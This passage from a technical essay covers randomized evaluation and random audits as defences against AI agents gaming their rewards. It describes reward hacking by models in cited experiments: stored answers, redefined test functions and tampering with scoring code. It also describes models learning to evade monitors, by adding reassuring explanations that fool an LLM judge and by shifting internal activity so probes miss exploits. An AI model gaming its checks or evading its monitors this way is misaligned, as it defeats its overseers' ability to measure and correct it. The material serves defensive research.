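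An announced lottery requires the evaluator to draw as promised. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness. One simple method is to publish a hash of a random seed before anyone submits work, then reveal the seed afterwards. Anyone can then check that the seed matches the hash and produces the evaluator's draws. The seed must stay secret until the agent has finished and be long enough that the agent can't find it by guessing.

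### Random weights and the agent's attitude to risk

So far the agent has wanted to be accepted. Many evaluations instead add up scores on several tasks, and the agent games them by working only on the tasks it finds easy. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service examinations should have unpredictable content so that candidates would study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea from Bentham to a modern proposal for less predictable assessments of English hospitals, and work out when unpredictability succeeds.

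Their agent divides its effort between two tasks. One takes λ times as much effort as the other, with λ above 1, and only the agent knows which. The evaluator wants balanced work. If it announces equal weights for both tasks, the agent puts all its effort into the easier one.

Offering agents a choice of contracts doesn't solve this. To get an agent to do both tasks, the evaluator must pay λ times as much for the harder one. But a contract that pays extra for task 2, meant for agents who find it hard, is even more attractive to agents who find it easy. Those agents choose that contract and do only task 2. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

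Their alternative is a coin toss after the work is done. One task earns the full weight β and the other earns kβ, where k is between −1 and 1. A risk-averse agent balances its effort so that it doesn't lose too much whichever way the coin lands. If it works on both tasks, the gap between its efforts is

ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k))

where r measures its risk aversion. The table shows the efforts for λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, which means that only one task counts.

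| Risk aversion r | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Below r = 0.4, the agent does no work on the harder task. A lower k makes the two outcomes of the toss differ more and strengthens the balancing, but it also exposes the agent to more risk, which the evaluator has to pay for.

Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced contract beats the coin toss in any of these cases:

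- The evaluator knows which task the agent finds easier, so it can set the weights to match.
- The agent finds both tasks equally easy, and the errors in measuring them are not perfectly correlated. Equal announced weights then produce the same effort with less risk.
- The agent isn't risk-averse enough for the toss to produce work on both tasks.
- The evaluator's wish for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for one task.

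The toss works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, when the agent is very risk-averse and the measurements are accurate, or when the measurement errors are small or highly correlated. In the limit, the evaluator does as well as if it knew which task the agent preferred.

An agent trained to maximize expected reward has r = 0. Before the toss, it expects a unit of work on either task to earn the average of the two weights, β(1 + k)/2. It would earn the same under equal announced weights, so it again does only the easier task.

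If an agent isn't risk-averse, a concave score can have the same effect as risk aversion. Suppose the agent has one unit of effort to divide between two test suites, its pass rate on each equals the effort it spends there, and the evaluator picks one at random to score. If the score is the pass rate itself, the agent's expected score is 0.5 however it divides its effort. If the score is the square root of the pass rate, the expected score is 0.5 when the agent works on only one suite and about 0.71 when it divides its effort equally.

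Here, however, the curve produces the balance. An evaluator that ran both suites and set the reward to the average of the two square roots would create the same incentive. The draw only saves the evaluator from running the second suite. Similarly, Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if contracts could be arbitrarily complex, an evaluator could replace any coin toss with an announced contract that creates the same incentives at a lower cost. They favour the toss because such contracts may be hard to describe and understand, which is probably less of an obstacle for a program that calculates rewards.

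Risk aversion doesn't always make uncertainty useful to the evaluator. In *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023), a firm announces a range of possible bonuses without telling workers that the amount depends on their division. The firm gains because workers respond to the announced average, while it pays the higher bonuses where they cost it least. As workers become more risk-averse, this gain shrinks to zero because the firm has to compensate them for the uncertainty. Workers have only one task, so their caution can't benefit the firm by making them balance their effort across several.

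The coin toss also needs less commitment than Braverman and Garg's lottery. Ederer and colleagues show that the results are the same if the evaluator chooses its probabilities while the agent is working, instead of announcing them beforehand. If the evaluator may choose the weights after seeing the agent's results, it does at least as well. It prefers the cheaper of the two payments, so the task the agent neglected is more likely to get the higher weight. This assumes the evaluator pays the agent and wants to pay less, while Braverman and Garg's evaluator wants only to be accurate.

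### Sharp rewards and agents that gamble

When results are noisy, one theoretical solution is to threaten a severe punishment for a very rare failure. The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that this can come close to the best possible outcome. Suppose an honest agent's results follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and shirking saves the agent 1 unit of effort but lowers the mean to −1. Results below −4 occur about 3 times in 100,000 for honest agents and 135 times in 100,000 for shirkers. A fine of about 760 units for such results makes shirking unprofitable and costs an honest agent 0.024 units on average. If only results below −6 are fined, the fine must rise to about 3.5 million units, but its average cost to an honest agent falls to 0.003.

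These figures depend on knowing exactly how likely very bad results are. If one honest run in 1,000 crashes for an unrelated reason and counts as a failure, the average fine for honest work rises by about 0.76 with the first limit and 3,500 with the second. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom raised this kind of objection in 1987, writing that Mirrlees's scheme "can be made to perform quite poorly" by small departures from its assumptions (quoted in Ederer and colleagues).

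The scheme also invites gaming when the agent acts over time, as Holmstrom (2018) notes in his Nobel lecture slides. An agent that can watch its results accumulate may stop working once it is safely above the limit. Holmström and Milgrom found conditions under which the best contract is linear, like a salesperson's commission. Each unit of progress then earns the same amount whatever has happened so far, so the agent has no reason to adjust its effort in response to its past results.

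Sharp rewards also encourage agents to create risk of their own. Suppose a coding agent can reliably pass 60% of the tests, but the evaluator gives a bonus only at 90%. The agent never earns the bonus by working steadily. A risky approach that passes 90% of the tests two-thirds of the time, and none of them otherwise, has the same 60% average but earns the bonus whenever it succeeds. If the reward were proportional to the pass rate, both approaches would earn the same on average.

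*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) analyses agents that can freely add this kind of noise. To discourage it, the evaluator must make the agent's utility *concave* in its results, meaning that each further improvement is worth no more to the agent than the one before. If the agent is indifferent to risk and can't receive less than a minimum payment, the evaluator's most profitable contract of this kind is linear. A high pass mark, or a prize for the best result only, violates this condition, so an evaluator that uses either should expect agents to prefer erratic methods, even if none of them cheats.

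A linear score removes the reward for gambling but, in the two-task model, still rewards neglecting harder work. The square-root score helps with both problems because it is concave and rewards balance. It still gives full credit for stored answers that pass every test, so it cannot replace a test that can detect them.

### Why other models find little use for randomness

*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) seems to contradict the results that favour randomizing. In its model, an agent has two attributes, must pass a test of each, and may alter its attributes before each test. For example, a bank can buy liquid assets before a test of liquidity, then sell them to look better in a test of its debts. Randomizing the order of the tests and keeping it secret makes this manipulation harder, because the plan often fails and the bank may have to satisfy both tests at once, which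 costs more.

Even so, Qiu and Shan prove that a fixed order with suitably strict tests is always at least as good as a random one. Their evaluator must never pass an unqualified agent, and wants to pass as many qualified ones as possible. Its tests have to be stricter than its real requirements, because agents that fall just short of those requirements could otherwise fake a pass. But strict tests also exclude some qualified agents unless they fake a little, and a fixed order makes that easier for them.

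To prove this, Qiu and Shan match each random-order design with a lottery between two fixed-order designs that passes at least as many qualified agents and no unqualified ones. The lottery's success rate is an average of the two designs' rates, so one of the fixed-order designs must do at least as well.

The ban on passing unqualified agents doesn't fully explain why Braverman and Garg reach a different conclusion. In their two-type example, an evaluator could obey the ban by accepting half the 2s and none of the 1s, and would be right 75% of the time. A fixed rule could obey it only by rejecting everyone. Two other assumptions matter more. Qiu and Shan's scale has no upper limit, so the evaluator can always set a higher threshold, and their agent must pass both tests in either order. Shuffling two compulsory tests differs from drawing one of two test suites at random, which makes an exploit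 of the other suite worthless.

The result changes when agents improve instead of faking, because an agent that has to satisfy both tests at once then becomes qualified by doing so. Qiu and Shan show that, under mild conditions, a secret random order can achieve the best possible outcome with tests no stricter than the real requirements.

But randomness may not help even when agents respond by really improving. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) studies a certifier that wants to raise average quality. Agents of differing ability choose how much to invest in quality, and a market pays them according to what their ratings reveal. If abilities follow a bell curve or many other common distributions, the best scheme is to reveal the quality of everyone above a minimum standard, without any randomness.

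Randomness helps in Xiao's model when there are fewer agents at each higher level of ability and medium ability is rare compared with high and low ability. The certifier can then give a seal to everyone who meets the standard and publish a detailed assessment of only some of them. Weaker agents invest partly for the chance to pass as better than they are, and the strongest invest so that they will stand out if the certifier publishes their assessment. Agents in the middle invest less, but this matters little if there are few of them.

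Before using a result from any of these models, a designer therefore has to decide whether high-scoring behaviour would be real improvement or gaming. Podimata counts a change as improvement if it alters a feature that causes the outcome the evaluator cares about, and as gaming if it alters only a proxy. For a coding agent, the answer can depend on which test suites could be drawn. If they are so varied that only a working program passes most of them, the agent's best way to prepare is to write a working program.

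### Treating equal work unequally

A random rule can accept one piece of work and reject an identical one. Braverman and Garg mention that the law may forbid this where applicants with identical features must get identical outcomes. Noisy evidence avoids the formal problem, because the evaluator treats identical readings alike. But the noise can still give two equally bad agents different readings, and therefore different outcomes.

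Geary and Gouk accept that the objection is serious, but they point out that an evaluator who uses a fixed rule strict enough to deter gaming knowingly rejects some good agents, often those least able to game it. They also note that an announced lottery is compatible with demands for transparency, since the evaluator can publish every rule and its probability. By contrast, a secret rule may conflict with laws like the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Haupt and Hitzig quote as requiring "clear, meaningful and uniform information" about the parameters that platforms use.

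Fixed rules can also be unfair to whole groups. Braverman and Garg consider two equally qualified groups, one of which finds faking easier, and an evaluator that must use the same cutoff for both. If the difference in difficulty isn't too large, the cutoff that is most accurate overall makes more errors on the smaller group, whether that group finds faking easier or harder. With enough noise in the evidence, nobody in either group fakes, so the evaluator is equally accurate for both. In some cases the noise also raises overall accuracy.

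A benchmark that compares AI models has a similar problem. Two models may be equally good at honest work but differ in how much effort they need to find exploits, so a fixed rule would rank the better exploiter higher. A lottery that makes exploits not worth the effort for either model would remove that advantage, but it would add luck to the ranking. Most of the luck averages out if the evaluator makes a separate draw for each of many tasks. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of acceptance on each task, its acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over 10 independent tasks and 1.6 points over 1,000. The expected gain from an exploit on each task stays the same. Luck can't average out in a single decision about whether to release a model, so the developer has to justify the result of one draw.

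## Checking a random sample of the work

Choosing a test suite at random does nothing against an exploit that fools every suite. To catch one, someone has to examine the work itself. An *audit* is a check that takes a lot of effort but reveals whether a piece of work is good, such as an engineer reading the agent's code line by line. The audit provides new information about the work's quality. Choosing which work to audit at random only reduces how much auditing is needed, because an agent that can't tell where the evaluator will look has to behave well everywhere.

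### Why noise can't replace the audit

To prove that a checker's records don't reveal its mistakes, Moya and colleagues compare two imaginary training runs with the same checker and random seed. Every answer the checker accepts in the first run is correct, but some it accepts in the second are wrong. The checker treats both runs alike, so they produce the same answers, scores, gradients and updates, and their records are identical. An alarm that uses only these records goes off equally often in both runs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

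Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help much in identifying which ones. For any division of the accepted answers into correct and wrong, there is another with the two groups swapped. A guess about one answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, so any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

Because of the same swap, no change to training is guaranteed to fix the problem. Any change that makes wrong answers rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the case where the two are swapped. Randomizing the change doesn't help, because a random choice provides no information about which case is real.

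These proofs concern guarantees that must hold no matter which accepted answers are wrong. Someone who knows that a compiler shouldn't contain a table of stored outputs can rule out many possibilities by reading the code. But that knowledge, like the findings of an audit, comes from outside the checker's verdicts.

Without outside information, training can reinforce errors that the checker accepts. In Moya and colleagues' simplest example, a model chooses between a correct answer, a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and another that it rejects. Whenever the accepted wrong answer is already more likely than the correct one, training raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In a larger simulation, the checker initially accepted two-thirds of the answers. When 10% of those were wrong, training improved both the score and the true success rate. At 30%, true success rose and then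 fell, and at 50% it fell throughout, while the score kept rising.

### How often to audit

Suppose the evaluator audits each task with probability p, and an audit of exploited work detects the exploit with probability q. An undetected exploit gains the agent g compared with honest work, and a detected one costs it F compared with honest work. The expected gain from exploiting is then

(1 − pq)g − pqF

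Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

pq ≥ g / (g + F)

In the running example, honest work scores 0.6 on average and stored answers score 1, so g is 0.4. The table shows the lowest audit rate that removes the reward for storing answers.

| Loss when caught (F) | Every audit detects the exploit | Half of audits detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 29% | 57% |
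| 10 | 3.8% | 7.7% |

The size of the loophole doesn't appear in the condition. What matters is whether the auditor can recognize the exploit.

### Where the condition fails

The cheapest way to satisfy the condition seems to be a huge penalty and very few audits, but many evaluators can't impose huge penalties. If the worst possible score is zero, an agent that would have scored 0.6 honestly can lose only 0.6. More generally, if honest work passes with probability h and a detected exploit scores zero, the condition becomes

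pq ≥ 1 − h

If audits always detect cheating, auditing 5% of the work is enough to deter it on a task that the agent can do honestly 95% of the time, but the evaluator has to audit 95% on a task that the agent can do only 5% of the time. The incentive to cheat is strongest on tasks the agent can't do, and a capped penalty deters least there. An audit rate based on average performance will be too low for those tasks.

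Audits also fail if the agent can recognize them. Suppose the evaluator audits 30% of tasks, just above the 29% in the table, but half of the audited tasks contain some clue, such as an unusual file name. The agent works honestly on those. The evaluator will audit only 15 of every 85 remaining tasks, or about 18%, so the agent does better by exploiting them. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing the sample after the agent has finished, as long as the sample comes from ordinary work and not a special set of test tasks.

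False accusations weaken deterrence from the other side, by making honesty less rewarding. If an audit wrongly condemns honest work with probability r, and the agent suffers the same loss F, the required audit rate rises to

p ≥ g / (qg + (q − r)F)

With q = 0.5, r = 0.1 and F = 1, the required audit rate is 67% instead of 57%, and honest agents lose 0.067 per task on average. Raising the penalty F to 10 lowers the required audit rate to 9.5% but raises honest agents' average loss to 0.095. If audits penalize honest and exploited work equally often, no audit rate is high enough to deter exploitation.

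### Penalties and screening during training

Developers can attach a *monitor* to the reward during training. A monitor examines every response for signs of an exploit, so p is 1, but it makes mistakes. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared two ways to use one. A *penalty* subtracts points from flagged responses, while *screening* drops them from the training data.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. The loophole was that the model could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. It did so in about 0.1% of responses before training. After 200 training steps without a monitor, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers to new problems.

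The next experiment added a monitor with access to the ground truth. Penalizing exploits kept their rate near zero. Screening dropped every exploit before it could receive any reward, but the rate still reached 0.9%. Some responses redefined the test function but also solved the problem. These didn't count as exploits, so training kept reinforcing the habit of redefining the function.

The researchers also made the monitor less accurate by randomly flipping some of its verdicts, and they tested real monitors. Across all accuracy levels, exploits appeared in more than 20% of responses in four screening runs but only one penalty run. The deterrence condition suggests this is because screening takes away the reward for a detected exploit but imposes no further loss. F is therefore roughly zero, and the condition requires pq to be 1. Undetected exploits still earn full credit. However, screening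 did less damage to honest learning. At equal monitor accuracy, the share of problems solved was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties.

A penalty can also fail. A correct program earned 3.5 points (3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for its format), and a wrong one earned only the 0.5. The penalty was 3 points. The table gives the expected reward when the monitor is equally accurate on exploits and honest work.

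| Behaviour | No monitor | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Honest work that succeeds 35% of the time | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Honest work that succeeds 5% of the time | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

With the 90% monitor, honest attempts get a higher average reward than exploits only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. Exploits spread in one run with this monitor, and *Steering RL Training* attributes this to the same comparison. An exploit received a reward of 0.8 on average, and a failed honest attempt received 0.5. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the exploit's average reward to −0.1, but it would also have increased the penalty for honest work that the monitor wrongly flagged.

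The table shows what training favours once the model has tried both behaviours often. It doesn't predict every run, and even inaccurate monitors often prevented exploits. One likely reason is that the model rarely tried the exploit at first, so a few early penalties could stop the model from learning it.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per condition instead of three. Adding easier problems to the training set reduced exploits both with and without a monitor, which supports the idea that hard problems are the weak point.

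They also found that accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. Simulated monitors with random errors and accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. A model can learn the pattern in a real monitor's errors because they are persistent, but random errors have no pattern to learn. One real monitor, a larger language model acting as judge, was more likely to miss exploits that came with a reassuring explanation after the code. The share of exploits with such an explanation rose from 5% to 29% under its supervision.

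The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model first found exploits that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity changed in ways that made the probe miss more. Probes trained on examples from the same coding task suppressed exploits much better than those trained on other data. But when the order of training problems changed, the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

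Wong and colleagues found that frequent or heavy penalties suppress exploits better but also give the model more reason to learn to evade the monitor. The q in the deterrence condition will therefore probably fall during training. An evaluator who measures it beforehand should leave the results of some audits out of the reward and use them to track how far q has fallen.

### Correcting training with a few audits

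Moya and colleagues use audits in a more targeted way. Each audit shows whether an accepted answer is correct. They use the incorrect answers to estimate what change to the model would make accepted errors rarer, and they add that change to the ordinary training update.

This change could also make correct answers rarer, because the same parameters produce both correct answers and errors. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the checker never rejects correct work, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. A correction that lowers the probability of accepted errors without changing the acceptance rate must then raise the probability of correct answers by the same amount.

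With random sampling, the evaluator doesn't have to audit every accepted answer. It audits each one with probability ρ and divides the weight of every error it finds by ρ. With ρ = 0.25, an error counts four times if an audit finds it and not at all otherwise, so its average weight is still 1. Auditing fewer answers makes the estimate noisier: the standard deviation of a single error's weight is 1.7 at ρ = 0.25 and about 10 at ρ = 0.01. Every accepted answer also needs some chance of an audit, since the estimate leaves out any kind of error that the evaluator never checks.

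They proved that accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common whenever the correction pushes against errors more strongly than the checker's rewards push towards them. The proof assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors, the gradients are exact and training moves in infinitely small steps. A partial sample can also work if its correction points in roughly the right direction.

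To test the method under more realistic conditions, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The checker looked only at the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before the main training, the model saw examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The main training used 320 responses in total over 20 rounds. The table gives averages over five runs on new problems.

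| Training | Accepted by the checker | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Checker's rewards only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Someone who saw only the acceptance rates would think that all four kinds of training had succeeded. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. The results at the three audit rates differ by about as much as results vary between runs, so they don't show that auditing a quarter of the answers is better than auditing half.

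The step that protects the acceptance rate mattered less than the audits themselves. With full auditing, the step raised correctness faster, to 85.0% after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it. But the simpler correction, which omits the step, reached 98.4% by the end.

The experiment favoured audits in several ways. The exploit was common from the start, the audits never made mistakes, and the model could do the task honestly. An agent that can't solve its task produces no correct answers for the correction to reinforce. On long programming tasks, the auditor may miss an exploit, and if its mistakes are systematic, the agent would learn to make them too.

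### What audits do to people

Field experiments with officials and companies test whether audits deter misconduct when the audited parties have real money at stake. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

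Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Missing spending was the difference between the cost estimated from this data and the cost in the village's accounts. It averaged 27.7% of the cost of the road without the promised audit and 19.2% with it. The 95% interval for this drop just includes zero, but a broader measure that adds related works such as drains shows a clearer drop, from 29.1% to 19.9%.

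Much of the money still went missing even though p was 1. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but mostly missing receipts and ignored procedures, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare, so q and F in the deterrence condition were both low. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

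Some of the corruption may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. With an audit coming, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. The average for all households was 30%. Olken finds some evidence that these jobs were favours, though the relatives may just have been reliable workers. An agent that faces audits of its code might similarly move its exploits to something the auditor doesn't read, such as its report on the work.

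Audits can also make other safeguards less effective. Olken had invited villagers in some places to meetings where officials explained their spending. On average, this made little difference to the total missing. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that the invitations and comment forms did reduce missing spending, but only in villages without an audit. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect the government to do it.

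Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimated that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mostly because officials came to expect legal consequences. This modest effect reflects what officials learned from being audited, not how the lottery affected every municipality that could be drawn.

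An auditor may have a reason to ignore violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that 29% of these audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

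The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

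The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the random rechecks. But the same auditors reported more honestly for factories in the new system than for their other clients, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. A developer that chooses and pays the evaluators of its own models creates the same conflict of interest as the old system. The same applies to an AI judge if its training rewards it for agreeing with the agent's developer.

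### When there are too few audits to go round

An evaluator can waste its audits by spreading them evenly over all the tasks. Suppose it can audit only 10% of tasks, and the agent works honestly on a task only if the chance of an audit is at least 29%. If the evaluator picks at random from all the tasks, the agent gains by exploiting every one. If it announces that it will pick only from a particular 34% of tasks, each of those has a chance of just over 29% of being audited, so the agent works honestly on them. The agent still exploits the rest, as it would have if the audits had been spread evenly.

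Edward Lazear (2006) analysed this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Police who can watch only a small part of a road may do better to announce where they are, because drivers will at least slow down there. Teachers face the same choice when they decide whether to tell students what an exam will cover.

For example, suppose an exam covers 20 of 100 topics, and students gain 1 point for each tested topic they have studied. If the topics are secret, studying any one of them earns 0.2 points on average. A student who will study a topic for any gain above 0.1 points will study all 100, while one who needs more than 0.5 points will study none. If the teacher announces the 20 topics, both students will study only those. Secrecy therefore leads the first student to learn more, but the second learns more if the topics are announced. In Lazear's terms, the content should be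 predictable if learning takes a lot of effort compared with the reward, and unpredictable otherwise.

For an AI agent, the same reasoning favours unpredictable tests of skills that it can learn easily, and concentrated audits where exploits earn a large reward or do the most harm. The students in Lazear's model respond to an announcement by learning the material, but an agent that knows the exact questions may store the answers instead. An evaluator should therefore announce the kind of work it will inspect but not the test cases.

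### Choosing at random what to act on

Sometimes an evaluator can check an answer only by acting on it. Suppose a company asks a forecaster how likely each of two designs is to succeed if built, and then builds the one with the higher forecast. The company can't check the other forecast, because it never built that design.

This gives the forecaster a reason to lie, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% for design A and 10% for design B, and the penalty is the squared error of the forecast for whichever design the company builds. If the forecaster is honest, the company builds A, and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says that A has a 5% chance, the company builds B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty is lower because B's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster gains by steering the company towards the design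 that is more likely to fail.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) found a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, which studies markets where traders' forecasts guide a decision. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the score by that chance. If option i has probability πᵢ and an expected penalty of Lᵢ, the forecaster's total expected penalty is

Σ πᵢ × (Lᵢ / πᵢ) = Σ Lᵢ

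The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing the decision and does best by being honest about every option. Moya and colleagues use the same weighting for their audits. In the example, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is now 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Saying 5% for A raises it to about 0.54, however the company divides the probability between the designs.

The drawback is that the company sometimes builds the worse design. Its scores are also noisier, because a rare choice counts heavily when it happens. The table shows both drawbacks for an honest forecaster.

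| Chance of building B | Average loss in the chance of success | Standard deviation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 percentage points | 0.4 |
| 5% | 2 percentage points | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.4 percentage points | 2.6 |

At 1%, a single wrong forecast for B can lose the forecaster 81 points, while the lie about A loses it only 0.2 points on average. An agent in training would need many rounds to learn that honesty scores better. The company also has to keep its commitment to build B when the draw selects it, even though everyone can see that A is better. No reasonable evaluator would do that for a decision such as releasing a dangerous model. The result also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. A forecaster that also wants B built for some other reason may still lie.

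### Answers that nobody reads

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a published warning would make its customers withdraw their money and guarantee that it fails. A forecaster that says 100% will be exactly right and get a squared-error penalty of zero, while one that honestly says 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a way to remove this incentive. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, a random draw hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores the hidden answer by comparing it with what happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed score, whatever it said.

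The oracle's answer now affects its score only when nobody sees the answer. Causing a bank run doesn't raise its score, so its best answer is 10%, the chance that the bank fails if nobody hears the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this a *counterfactual oracle*, because even when people read the answer, it describes what would have happened if they hadn't.

That makes the answer less useful when people want to know what will happen after they act on it. Informative scores are also rare. If the draw hides 1% of the answers, the oracle gets one per 100 questions on average, and people don't get the answer to that question, even if it's urgent. The oracle also must not be able to predict which answers the draw will hide, or it could answer those accurately and use the others for something else without lowering its score.

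## Testing whether added noise has removed the exploit

After an evaluator adds noise, a known exploit often becomes rarer. The agent may have dropped it because it no longer improves the agent's score. But the agent may also have had too little time to adapt, or it may have switched to an exploit the auditors don't recognize. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator has to let an agent try hard to beat the noisy evaluation, and then audit its work.

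### The procedure

1. Fix the noise distribution. Before seeing any results, write down what the noise changes, how large it is, and whether every attempt gets a fresh draw. Otherwise it is tempting to keep adjusting the noise until one version happens to look good.
2. Let the agent optimize against the noisy evaluation. An agent that trained without noise had no reason to look for exploits that tolerate it. Train a second agent on the clean evaluation for comparison, with the same tasks and the same amount of computing.
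3. Compare the score with audited quality. Auditors examine a random sample of work from both agents, without knowing which agent produced it. They record how often the work is good and how often it contains an exploit.
4. Vary the noise level. Retrain at several levels, including zero and at least one level above the planned one.
5. Measure the loss to honest work. Take work that auditors have already confirmed as honest and score it at each noise level. Also check how much the noise slows honest learning.
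6. Repeat with best-of-many selection. Let the agent make 100 attempts, for example, keep the one with the highest score, and audit that one.

The second step is easy to skip because it takes the most resources. Randomized defences of image classifiers often looked stronger than they were until researchers tested them against attackers that averaged over the randomness, as an agent does during training.

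### Cheaper checks before training

An evaluator that already knows of an exploit can test it without training anything. In the running example, it would submit the table of stored answers and an honest program 100 times each under the planned noise. If the table still has the higher average score, the noise is too weak or in the wrong place.

Passing this check doesn't show whether other exploits still work. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks where the agent could edit the scoring code and read the test data. When they computed the score with an untouched copy of the code, editing the agent's copy no longer helped, but the attacker still accessed the test data in every episode.

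In their experiment, two language models that had not been told to cheat tampered with the scoring code in half of their episodes. Scoring with the untouched copy of the code reduced successful tampering to zero and raised the median running time by 25–31%. When an ordinary repair like this is available, there is little reason to rely on noise.

An automated search can find loopholes that nobody knows about yet. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program many odd inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes the checkers used in RLVR. A program generates many kinds of wrong answers and passes each one to the ordinary checker and to a stricter version. Any answer that only the ordinary checker accepts points to a possible loophole.

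Ray tested this by building faults into several simple checkers. One accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it counted printed text as a correct result. Requiring the right return value cut the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. With a faulty mathematics checker, a search that kept the highest-scoring answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97, although only 15% of its answers were right. Trying templates at random from a fixed pool found an exploit within four queries every time.

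These were toy tasks with deliberate bugs, so real checkers may do much better. Ray tested an existing checker, math-verify, and found that it accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, which some evaluators would allow. Another tool accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so a low rate of false acceptance is reassuring only if the checker also accepts good work.

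A similar check can show where training is likely to go wrong. In Zhang's experiment with gaps in real test suites, checking the untrained model's answers predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. If the search finds a loophole that works in many variations, the loophole is probably wide, and the evaluator should repair it directly. After adding noise, the evaluator can repeat the search, scoring each candidate enough times to average the noise out.

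### How many runs the test needs

Suppose 10% of runs contain an exploit without noise, and the evaluator wants to know whether noise has cut this to 5%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm of the experiment needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

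With these rates, n is about 435 per arm, so the auditors have to examine 870 runs in total. Rare exploits require far more runs, with about 4,700 per arm needed to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%.

The formula assumes independent runs, but answers from the same trained model are not independent. One model may learn the exploit early in training and use it everywhere, while another never learns it. Suppose each arm has five trained models that give 87 answers each, and answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.05. The 435 answers in each arm then carry about as much information as 435 / (1 + 86 × 0.05) ≈ 82 independent answers. Training more models helps more than collecting more answers from each.

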